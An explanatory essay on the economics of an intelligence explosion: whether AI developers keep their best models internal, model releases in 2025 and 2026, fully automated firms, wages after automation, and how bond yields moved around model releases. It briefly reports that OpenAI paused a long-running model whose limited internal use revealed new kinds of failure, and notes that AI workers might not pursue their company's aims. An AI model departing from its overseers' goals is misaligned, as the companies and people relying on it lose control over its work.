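A developer could also use its best model to compete with its own customers. Big Technology's July 2026 essay *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the right strategy depends on how far ahead a developer is. If one or two developers are far ahead of the rest, they should sell access to their models at a high markup. If several are tied, they should sell products built on their models. A developer with a narrow lead might do best to keep its newest model for internal use and build products that nobody could match with older models. The essay puts OpenAI and Anthropic in this last position.

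But owning a valuable input doesn't make a company good at every business that uses it. Shopping centres lease space to clothes shops instead of selling clothes, because the shops know their trade and the landlord can collect much of the profit as rent. An AI developer that wanted to replace its customers in medicine or law would need licences, sales staff and buyers' trust. Better AI would supply some of the knowledge it lacks, but it would still have to obtain the licences.

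Financial trading is a more convincing case for keeping a model internal. Suppose a trader notices a 1 percent price gap between two exchanges and can trade $100 million a year on it. The gap is worth $1 million a year if no one else knows about it. If a second trader learns of it and their competition narrows the gap to half a percent, together they earn only $500,000. A model that finds such gaps therefore loses value as more people use it, whereas a hospital that uses a model for scheduling loses nothing when a law firm uses the same one. The argument doesn't extend far beyond trading, and a developer of Anthropic's size would need huge trading profits to replace $17 billion of sales a quarter.

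Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't advance research. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) lists misuse filters, user interfaces, legal work and extra training in skills such as making slides. Patel expects these burdens to grow while the benefits of release shrink, because a leading developer would come to care more about reaching superintelligence first than about selling slightly more of its current AI. Each new model might also provoke a political backlash if it visibly replaced another group of workers.

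Demand for the best model may be limited too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, let alone its successors. If most customers are content with the previous model, a developer loses little by selling them that instead of its best one.

### Reasons to sell

Money is the main reason to sell, and it came up in ten of Field and colleagues' interviews. A start-up founder told them that people overrate the chance of secrecy because developers "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. Big Technology says that withholding the best models would probably destroy the income from selling access by the token, a serious problem for companies preparing to go public. That month, Altman rejected the idea of withholding them, saying that concentrated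 power over AI was terrifying and that the best AI should be in everyone's hands.

Customers' complaints and corrections can also help a developer improve its next model. A developer that sold nothing would have to find its models' failures itself, although this matters less in AI research, where its own staff are expert users.

A developer that keeps its best model for internal use can also lose customers to rivals. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading company would lose half its market share in about four months if it stopped improving its products. A developer can withhold its best model without risking sales only while its public model is better than its rivals' models. With a three-month lead, it can keep each new model to itself for up to three months and still sell the best model on the market.

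An intelligence explosion could loosen this constraint. Suppose the same developer's research doubles in speed while its rivals' research continues at the same pace. After six months it is nine months ahead, measured at the rivals' pace. It could keep eight months of that lead to itself and still sell a slightly better model than anyone else. Revenue from that model would then pay for research with the private one, so the developer would not have to sell its best model to raise cash.

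### Would everyone stop selling?

Contributors to AI safety forums have debated whether several equally advanced developers might all stop selling at once. In a simple version, each must spend $10 million to start selling its model. A single seller would earn $100 million. If two or more sell, competition drives the price down to the cost of running the models, and each seller loses its $10 million. Every developer would most like to be the only seller, but would rather have no sellers than several.

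This truce would not last, because any developer can make $90 million by starting to sell while the others hold back. The others can punish it by selling too, but it can then stop selling, keep its early profit and be no worse off than before. The developers would all hold back only if selling also did the seller more than $90 million of harm, for example by giving competitors a valuable research tool. That harm grows as models get better at AI research, so a general refusal to sell is more plausible during an intelligence explosion than it is today. Still, it is hard to find an industry in which no company offers a service that one of them could profitably provide. The first developer to sell might also keep some of its customers after others enter the market, as ChatGPT kept many of its users after other models had caught up.

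### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Developers have always used their models before selling them. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and other preparations before it released GPT-4 in 2023. In the summer of 2025 it had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that this model would stay inside the company for months while customers got GPT-5.

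Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had the model for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it gave access only to Project Glasswing, a consortium of technology companies that would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a full technical description of a model without offering the model for sale.

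Anthropic's stated reason was the risk of misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that models this capable could help people carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons, and that the company developed its Fable models to offer similar capabilities more widely. OpenAI told its investors that the reason was Anthropic's lack of compute, according to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. Some customers also suspected that Anthropic had weakened its existing products to free chips for Mythos. Anthropic confirmed to Axios that it had changed how much its coding tool reasoned by default, but denied that Mythos or a shortage of compute was the cause (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

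OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a competitor look short of chips. The choice of partners also fits the misuse explanation better than a wish to protect a research lead, since one partner was Amazon Web Services, whose parent company develops its own models. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale by 12 June, after building the safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why the company would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and looks for the answer in the economic pressure to sell. A shortage of chips may have been another reason to wait. Whatever the reasons, Anthropic's own staff had the model throughout.

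The US government caused the next delays. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that Fable returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions within two weeks. OpenAI had said this was not its preferred way to release models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), so the episode is poor evidence of what developers would do without government restrictions.

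A better test of motive is whether the developer also stops its own staff from using the model. Refusing to sell a dangerous model can serve both safety and commercial advantage, but a company gains no research advantage from a model its staff can't use. OpenAI passed this test in July, when it paused access to a long-running model until it had added new tests and monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of the model had revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests missed.

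In August OpenAI restricted its own researchers' work on Astra because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks. Over the following week, the chips devoted to Astra in one important kind of training and experimentation fell by 59 percent. But researchers moved most of the work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI's figures don't measure how much research the weaker models produced, but they show that chips withheld from one project don't have to go to customers.

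By November the debate had shifted to whether to sell some models at all. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. They said both companies had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and that staff were discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use or stop training them. An unreleased version of Claude had already proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

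The delay between internal use and public sale has not clearly grown longer. Anthropic took at most three and a half months between using Mythos internally and selling Fable publicly, while OpenAI took six months with GPT-4. But because research has sped up, a delay of the same length now means a bigger gap in capability between internal and public models.

### A secret intelligence explosion

A developer might want to hide an intelligence explosion as well as profit from it. If news got out, competitors could spend more, foreign governments could try to steal the model, and the developer's own government might shut the project down or take it over.

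Sceptics answer that satellites can photograph data centres, that employees talk, and that a company with nothing to show can't raise money. The first objection is weak because a software intelligence explosion needs no new chips, and a data centre full of automated researchers looks the same from outside as one serving customers. Automation also weakens the second, because a developer can monitor everything its AI workers do and erase their memories, so only a few people would need to know the whole plan. Even if one of them spoke out, the public might dismiss the warning after years of exaggerated claims about AI.

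The developer could raise money by selling weaker models. Suppose a secret intelligence explosion required $50 billion of compute, another invented figure. Anthropic would spend that much on compute and infrastructure in about five quarters at its third-quarter rate.

Complete secrecy still looks unlikely. Mills found plenty of insiders willing to talk, and OpenAI has published figures on how its researchers use AI, including that agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. But outsiders depend heavily on what the companies and their employees choose to tell them. For several months, a developer could conceal how fast it was progressing, even if outsiders knew it was making progress, and most of an intelligence explosion might happen in that time.

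### What outsiders would stop seeing

Customers learn what AI can do mainly by using it. If developers kept their best models for internal use, a company deciding whether to train staff or buy new software would be planning around an old model. It might then face several generations of progress at once when a developer released a newer one.

If a company kept its best model for internal use, investors couldn't judge the model's value by what customers paid for it. They could still watch a listed company's spending. If the company moved chips from serving customers to research, its revenue per dollar of compute should fall. Anthropic's did fall in the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic also bought a lot of short-term compute that quarter, and investors can't tell from the accounts how much of it went to research.

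Estimates of the gap between developers would also become less reliable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on 3 December that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, but it compared only public models. If the leader had an internal model three months ahead of its public one, the real gap would be about six months.

If a developer kept its best model for internal use, governments would lose the chance to examine it at release, when many safety rules apply. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also require developers to report on the risks of internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that such reports cover a model's capabilities, how the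 company uses it, its safeguards and who oversees it.

It would be especially useful to know how companies divide their compute between internal research and customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests comparing the compute that runs a company's own research agents with the compute that serves customers, because both amounts would rise if the business simply grew. Companies probably track these figures already. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sketch a public disclosure in which a company racing ahead devotes 66 percent of its compute to capabilities research, and one that has slowed down devotes 20 percent. They warn that companies would have strong incentives to mislabel their work, so auditors would need to check the underlying records.

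Patel would go further and bar developers from using a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. Selling a model would then be required for research instead of distracting from it, and a developer could complete at most about four generations a year. *Beware delaying public deployment* supports a similar order of release but concedes that competitors could use the public models to speed up their own research. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research, which would address that problem but also prevent outsiders from testing the ability that drives an intelligence explosion.

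## Companies, wages and ownership when AI can do all the work

Most companies don't develop AI models, so an intelligence explosion would affect them mainly by changing what they can buy. If AI could do any job as well as the best people, a company could grow by renting more chips instead of hiring. People could still earn wages, but their pay would increasingly depend on the cost of having a machine do the same work.

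### Companies made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. Patel argues that people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and too little on the advantages of being digital.

A company could copy an AI worker along with everything it had learned. Google could run a million copies of its best AI engineer, or copy a team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Because the cost of training would be spread across all the copies, the company could afford to train an AI far more thoroughly than it trains a person. If training an AI to design chips as well as the best human designer cost $100 million (an invented figure), a company that ran 10,000 copies would pay $10,000 per copy for training.

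Copies of an AI chief executive could also replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, and a central AI could absorb what each copy learned. Filling a role would cost as much as the compute it used, so a company would spend the most on roles where better decisions were worth the most. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on compute for its AI chief executive. But better decisions would have to earn the company more than that, and the thousandth simulation of a merger is probably worth much less than the first.

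Successful companies today can't copy themselves, because their know-how and culture depend on particular people. An automated company could copy itself into a new industry, keep the changes that worked and copy the result. Competition would then improve companies much faster than it does now.

Patel is only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such companies would work. One weakness is that copies share blind spots. If ten reviewers each miss one error in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will miss only one error in ten billion. Ten identical copies might all miss one in ten. Patel also assumes that AI workers would pursue only the company's profits. Companies can't yet count on that, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when it had to pause a long-running model and add monitoring.

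AI might replace managers first, since they work mostly on computers. In the imagined history *Looking back from 2041*, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Within a few years, AI takes over management under human boards of directors, while people keep many physical jobs until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s.

### Larger firms or smaller ones

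If a company could create a worker for any task, it might have little reason to buy from other companies. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist to avoid the costs of using a market, such as finding a supplier, agreeing on a price and checking the work. But running a company has costs too, because someone has to coordinate and monitor the staff. A company therefore grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as paying another company to do it.

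AI could reduce either the cost of managing work inside a company or the cost of arranging for another firm to do it. In an invented example, a company needs a legal review. Its own lawyers would cost $100 for the work, plus $20 to manage them. An outside firm would charge $95, but finding the firm, negotiating with it and checking its work would cost the company another $30.

| | Own staff | Outside firm | Cheaper choice |
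|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $120 | $125 | Own staff |
| Management costs fall to $5 | $105 | $125 | Own staff |
| Contracting costs fall to $5 | $120 | $100 | Outside firm |
| Both fall to $5 | $105 | $100 | Outside firm |

Patel expects management costs to fall so much that companies become far larger. Copies of one AI could share information almost perfectly, and a company can inspect its own AI workers' records more easily than a supplier's. But AI agents could also make outside suppliers easier to use, by comparing thousands of them, drafting contracts and inspecting every delivery. A business with three employees could then rent a legal department by the hour and might compete with companies that employ thousands.

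Patel doubts that one company would take over the whole economy, even if internal coordination became very easy. A company's plans can drift from what customers want, and its managers learn this from its losses. A company without competitors could repeat the same mistake for much longer.

When both kinds of cost have nearly disappeared, as in the last row, the work goes to whoever can do it most cheaply. If every company can rent the same AI at the same price, who can do it most cheaply will depend on what else each company owns.

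### What stays scarce

Patel expects private data to be the main advantage. General Motors could copy engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would still lack Tesla's driving software and the millions of hours of driving data behind it. But that advantage might not last if AI learned to drive from much less data.

Physical advantages should be harder to erode. High-speed traders send prices over chains of microwave towers, and *The Intelligence Consolidation* explains that the technique is well known but good tower sites are severely limited. A better AI could help a competitor plan a route, but it couldn't create another tower site along the best route.

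Mine owners are in a similar position. If AI and robots cut the cost of mining a tonne of copper from $6,000 to $2,000, and anyone could open a mine, competition would push the price towards $2,000 and customers would get most of the benefit. But if good deposits were scarce and demand kept growing, the price could stay high and the mine owners would keep the difference.

Other advantages last only until competitors can reproduce them. A power station takes years to build, though robots might build it faster. A licence protects its holder until the government issues more. A bank or hospital may keep customers who want an institution they know and can sue, but a newcomer could earn the same trust through years of good service. Consultancies and advertising agencies look much more exposed, because their main asset is what their staff know.

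### Companies that trade with one another

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, on Slate Star Codex, imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars and replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. An automated investment fund then buys the company, which stops selling to families and makes batteries for trucks that supply other automated companies. Each step is profitable, but by the end the company no longer seems to serve anyone. In the simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses the robots to produce steel, and the two trade with each other forever.

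An economist would ask who owns the two companies. Whatever a company earns after paying its suppliers goes to somebody as wages, interest, rent or profit. If the two companies make a profit of $10 million a year, that money belongs to their shareholders, who can spend it or reinvest it. If a fund owns the companies, the money belongs to the fund's owners. Alexander also concludes that ownership leads back to humans, whom he calls the "stockholders of last resort," but he then asks, "is this right?"

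The accounting correctly shows who is entitled to the money, but collecting it requires courts and boards that can make the companies pay. Patel expects shareholders to find it much harder to supervise AI managers who know everything about a company while outsiders know almost nothing. Alexander worries that small departures from what people want could accumulate through many layers of companies. If each of a hundred layers served the next 99 percent faithfully, only about 37 percent of the original purpose would survive.

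Alexander didn't expect an economy like this to develop, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge too suddenly.

### What companies reported by early 2026

Companies were far from full automation at the start of 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026.

| | Companies using AI | Effect on employment, past three years | Expected effect on productivity, next three years |
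|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | −0.09% | +2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | −0.14% | +1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | +0.07% | +0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | +0.32% | +0.9% |
| All four | 69% | About zero | +1.4% |

Most companies used AI, but not intensively. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on their company's employment or productivity. They expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British executives who expected cuts thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5 percent.

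In a survey by the Bank of Canada (2026), 18 percent of companies expected to hire fewer people over three years because of AI, while 9 percent expected to hire more.

These surveys would be slow to detect a radical change. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives to choose among five ranges, and counted any effect above 5 percent as 7.5 percent. If one company in a hundred had expected to halve its staff, the true average would have been about 0.4 percentage points lower than reported. The survey also left out companies that did not yet exist, and new companies may find it easiest to automate everything. Executives answered before the large improvements in AI during 2026.

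It is also unclear whether companies that use AI are more productive. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive British companies were more likely to use AI, but the Bennett School (2026) found that British users and non-users looked almost identical. Even a clear difference would not show that AI had caused it, because productive companies may adopt new technology sooner.

### The arithmetic of wages

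The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to wages. Full automation would probably raise output enormously and reduce the labour share, so wages could rise or fall.

| | Output per worker | Labour share | Average wage | Capital income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100,000 | 60% | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Output up tenfold, small share left | $1,000,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $900,000 |
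| Output up tenfold, tiny share left | $1,000,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $970,000 |

If output grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 10 percent, wages rise by two thirds. If the share falls to 3 percent instead, wages halve. Wages would stay the same at a share of 6 percent. Income from capital rises more than twentyfold in both cases.

An average wage also doesn't show how pay is distributed. An average of $100,000 could mean that one worker in ten earns $1 million and the others earn nothing.

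Hanson explains in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* why wages might rise for a long time before falling. At first, computers do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, which makes workers in the other jobs more valuable. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. If those prices halved every two years, a wage of $60,000 would fall below $2,000 within ten years, too little to live on in a rich country.

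The economist Bryan Caplan, who discussed the forecast with Hanson, reports in *What the Future Holds* that Hanson expected wages to fall to subsistence level for both people and robots. But Hanson also thought the human minority might keep a high standard of living, which is compatible with subsistence wages if people live mainly on income from property.

### A race between automation and investment

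In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can do. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume machines take over tasks that need more and more computing. In their model, people's work stays valuable as long as there are plenty of machines for the automated tasks and too few people for the rest.

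If there are enough machines to do the work of nine people for every human worker, human labor stays scarce until machines can do 90 percent of the tasks. After that, the remaining tasks don't need everyone, so some people compete directly with machines, and wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work. If investors have meanwhile built enough machines to do the work of 19 people per worker, wages don't fall this far until machines can do 95 percent of the tasks.

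Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

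With full automation, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat, at about 36 percent of their starting level under Korinek and Suh's parameter values.

In this model, faster automation helps workers up to a point, as long as some tasks always remain for people. Wages eventually grow 2 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and 18 percent a year if machines take over 9 percent. Beyond that, investment can't keep up with automation. Wage growth falls to 12 percent a year at an automation rate of 12 percent, and wages collapse if the automation rate exceeds 18 percent.

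An intelligence explosion could lower wages by speeding up automation past the point where workers benefit. But automated research could also make the whole economy more productive, which raises wages in an extension of the model.

The size of the collapse in wages is much less certain than the mechanism behind it. Trammell and Korinek note that different versions of the model fit today's economy equally well but imply different wages after full automation.

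### Wages tied to the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages, though not about the labour share. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy must keep expanding to grow, from supplementary work, which it need not expand. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary. As compute becomes abundant, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work.

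In both kinds of work, nobody will pay a person more than the cost of having AI do the same job:

wage ≤ price of compute × compute needed for the same work

If replacing an accountant takes five chips, and each chip costs $20,000 a year to use, an accountant can earn at most $100,000 a year. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for accounting alone, the limit falls to about $50,000. But if they halve the compute needed for every job, each chip produces twice as much and becomes twice as valuable, so the limit stays at $100,000. In this model, the limit on workers' wages falls when AI improves faster at their job than at others.

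The labour share falls towards zero because the supply of compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. Trammell and Korinek's figures suggest how long this might take. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual workers, and that number had been doubling every ten months. At that rate, virtual workers would match the world labour force of roughly 3.5 billion in about seven years. Software more efficient than the brain would shorten this, while a shortage of robots would delay the effect on physical work.

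Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI can't be lower than in an economy without AI or compute. Otherwise a group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AI, work as before and produce more than they added to the AI economy.

This guarantee still allows wages to fall below today's level, because workers today already benefit from machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after full automation equal what people would earn with no machines at all, which is almost two thirds below the starting level. The guarantee also depends on the assumption in Restrepo's proof that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would need land and energy, and might have to outbid AI companies for them.

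The effect on workers also depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually, which gives workers time to move to other occupations. When compute is plentiful and algorithms are the obstacle, a single discovery can suddenly cut pay in an occupation. A software intelligence explosion would probably look more like the second case in jobs that AI could do with little compute.

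### What decides the direction

Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages end up unchanged once investors have built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the existing population gains overall from trading with them, although people in some occupations may lose. Likewise, adding machines raises total wages if the machines differ even slightly from people.

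Wages can still fall if companies switch from buying tools for people to buying robots. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, wages rise only if technology improves fast enough in the part of the economy that employs people. If a third of the income there goes to the owners of equipment, that technology has to improve more than half as fast as robots do. If robots improved by 20 percent a year, that technology would have to improve by more than 10 percent.

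Scarce natural resources are the other main threat to wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AI workers could multiply much faster than the other inputs they need. If AI multiplies the workforce by 100 while the supply of land stays fixed, wages fall by about a fifth when land earns 5 percent of income and by three quarters when it earns 30 percent. Better technology would have to raise output per worker fourfold to make up for the larger fall.

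In the 5 percent case, which is closer to today's economy, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that wages would keep rising unless the elasticity of substitution between people and machines exceeded 20, even if all new technology improved only the machines. A permanent collapse in wages therefore requires machines that replace people almost perfectly, but a temporary one could happen more easily because investors need time to build enough machines to make people scarce again.

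Some customers might also insist on dealing with a person. Trammell and Korinek suggest childcare, sport and religious services as examples. Korinek and Suh find that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

### People who own no capital

When wages halved in the earlier example, income from capital reached $970,000 per worker. A person with an average share of the capital would be far richer than before, but one who owned nothing would have to live on a wage of $30,000. Buying AI shares in advance could protect workers, but many have little to invest. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) assumes that only capitalists and skilled workers save, and finds that automation is good for growth and bad for equality.

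Restrepo suggests a universal income as one way to share the gains. In the example, a tax of about 3 percent on capital income would fund $30,000 a year for every worker, enough to restore the old standard of living. The tax would slow investment, but in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy this would only reduce growth from 18 percent a year to about 17 percent. A 20 percent tax would reduce it to 13 percent.

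The strongest objection is that people who depended on the payments would have little political power to defend them. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, so governments and employers have to take workers' interests seriously. After full automation, as Restrepo says, "we would not be missed." A country without data centres or AI companies would also have little to tax.

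Restrepo also suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it. Unlike land, chips have to be built and regularly replaced, so private investors would build fewer if the government took most of the return. The government could buy the chips instead, but it would then bear the losses when they became obsolete.

Alexander hopes that governments and charities might give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. Shares would be a legal claim that a government could not cancel as easily as a welfare benefit. But people who need money may sell their shares too early, as many Russians did with the privatisation vouchers they received in 1992. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from spreading their risk.

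Governments could also try to protect wages directly by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh calculate that this could benefit workers significantly, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output. Letting automation continue and compensating workers from the extra output would, in principle, be cheaper. Workers might still prefer slower automation if they doubted the compensation would last.

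## How investors finance and price an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would require a great deal of spending, mostly on chips, before it brought in any revenue, so investors have to guess whether it will happen. Their guesses affect interest rates and share prices. Economists have tried to infer investors' expectations from these rates and prices, but this is harder than it looks.

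### Why expected growth raises interest rates

Someone who earns $50,000 today and expects to earn $500,000 in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If everyone expects the same, many people want to borrow and few want to lend, so the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) has to rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and add that people who expect to die soon would also stop saving. Investors who foresee either explosive growth or human extinction should therefore demand a much higher rate on long-term loans.

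In a standard model, the real rate is

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²v

Here ρ measures people's impatience, g is the yearly growth in consumption they expect, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the variance of growth, a measure of its uncertainty. Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more when they might end up poor.

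With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, the rate is 3 percent if people expect growth of 2 percent a year and 21 percent if they expect growth of 20 percent.

| What people expect | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year | 3% | 5% |
| Growth of 2% and a 2% yearly chance of extinction | 5% | 7% |
| Growth of 20% a year | 21% | 41% |
| Growth of 20%, with a standard deviation of 30 points | 16.5% | 23% |

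The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Economists usually put γ between 0.5 and 5, which at 20 percent growth gives rates from 11 to 101 percent.

Historical data support the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real yields were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. These periods overlap heavily, so the data contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. Forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. But no country in modern times has expected growth of 20 percent a year for decades, so applying the formula to such growth requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

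The link could also fail in two ways that matter for AI, though neither applies to extinction. If people care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours, a boom that enriches everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. An extra dollar might also stay valuable if AI kept inventing things worth buying, such as treatments that add healthy years of life.

### A small chance is hard to see

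When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, real interest rates at 30- to 50-year maturities were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Investors might also have given explosive growth a modest chance. For example, a bond might pay $1,000 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, in an economy where growth will either stay at 2 percent a year or jump to 20 percent after ten years. As before, ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1.

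| Chance of the jump | Price of the bond today | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $407 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $367 | 3.3% |
| 50% | $209 | 5.2% |
| 100% | $11 | 15.0% |

If growth jumps, people will be 67 times richer when the bond pays out, so the payout will matter little to them. The bond's price therefore depends mainly on the chance that growth stays ordinary. A one-in-ten chance of an explosion adds only a third of a percentage point to the yield. Changes in public borrowing or central-bank policy could easily hide an increase that small.

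Low long-term interest rates are good evidence that most investors don't confidently expect explosive growth. They are weak evidence against a one-in-ten chance of it, and very little evidence about an acceleration within AI laboratories that doesn't reach the wider economy.

Investors who think long-term interest rates are too low can sell borrowed long-term bonds and buy them back after rates have risen. But they have to pay the interest on those bonds while they wait, and they profit only if other investors change their minds in time. For investors who expect extinction, that means before it happens. A mistake in long-term rates could therefore last for years. In an interview recorded in March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest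 rates.

Interest rates could also rise because people compete for wealth before AI transforms the economy. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that accept a lower return on productive capital because owning wealth will give them an advantage later. In the model, rates can rise well before any technological breakthrough.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

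The level of interest rates reflects everything investors think about the future, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how yields on US government bonds changed around news about AI. The July 2026 version covers the weeks before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

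Yields fell around the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The formula implies that they should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth. The fall began two or three weeks before the release, which makes sense if some investors heard about the models early. Outside testers had advance access to several of them.

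To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates within each year, measured the yields around them and repeated this 5,000 times. They also split the releases by whether the median forecast date for general AI among users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13 releases) at around the same time. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a movement as large as the one observed, after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

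| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Yields fell mainly around the releases that looked like good news for AI progress. Another test, which allows for one company's release prompting another's but covers only releases up to early July 2025, gives weaker results, with figures of 8 and 15 percent when the two groups are combined. Removing any single date makes little difference. The fall around good-news releases also remains after controlling for economic surprises and stock-market volatility, though mainly for longer bonds.

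Taken literally, the standard model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 percentage points. The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by γ, which Andrews and Farboodi set at 2. Changes in uncertainty seem to have played little part.

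These numbers become implausible when added up. Over 30 releases, the annual probability of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or limitless abundance, would have fallen by a total of 2.93 percentage points. A probability can't fall below zero, so unless other news raised it between releases, investors in late 2022 must have put it at about 3 percent or more. At 3 percent a year, the chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years is about 60 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the low real interest rates of the time.

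### Why good news might lower yields

Yields fell around the model releases that led forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. This fits poorly with the simplest explanation, that the new models disappointed investors, who then expected less growth. Economists have therefore looked for reasons why progress in AI might lower yields.

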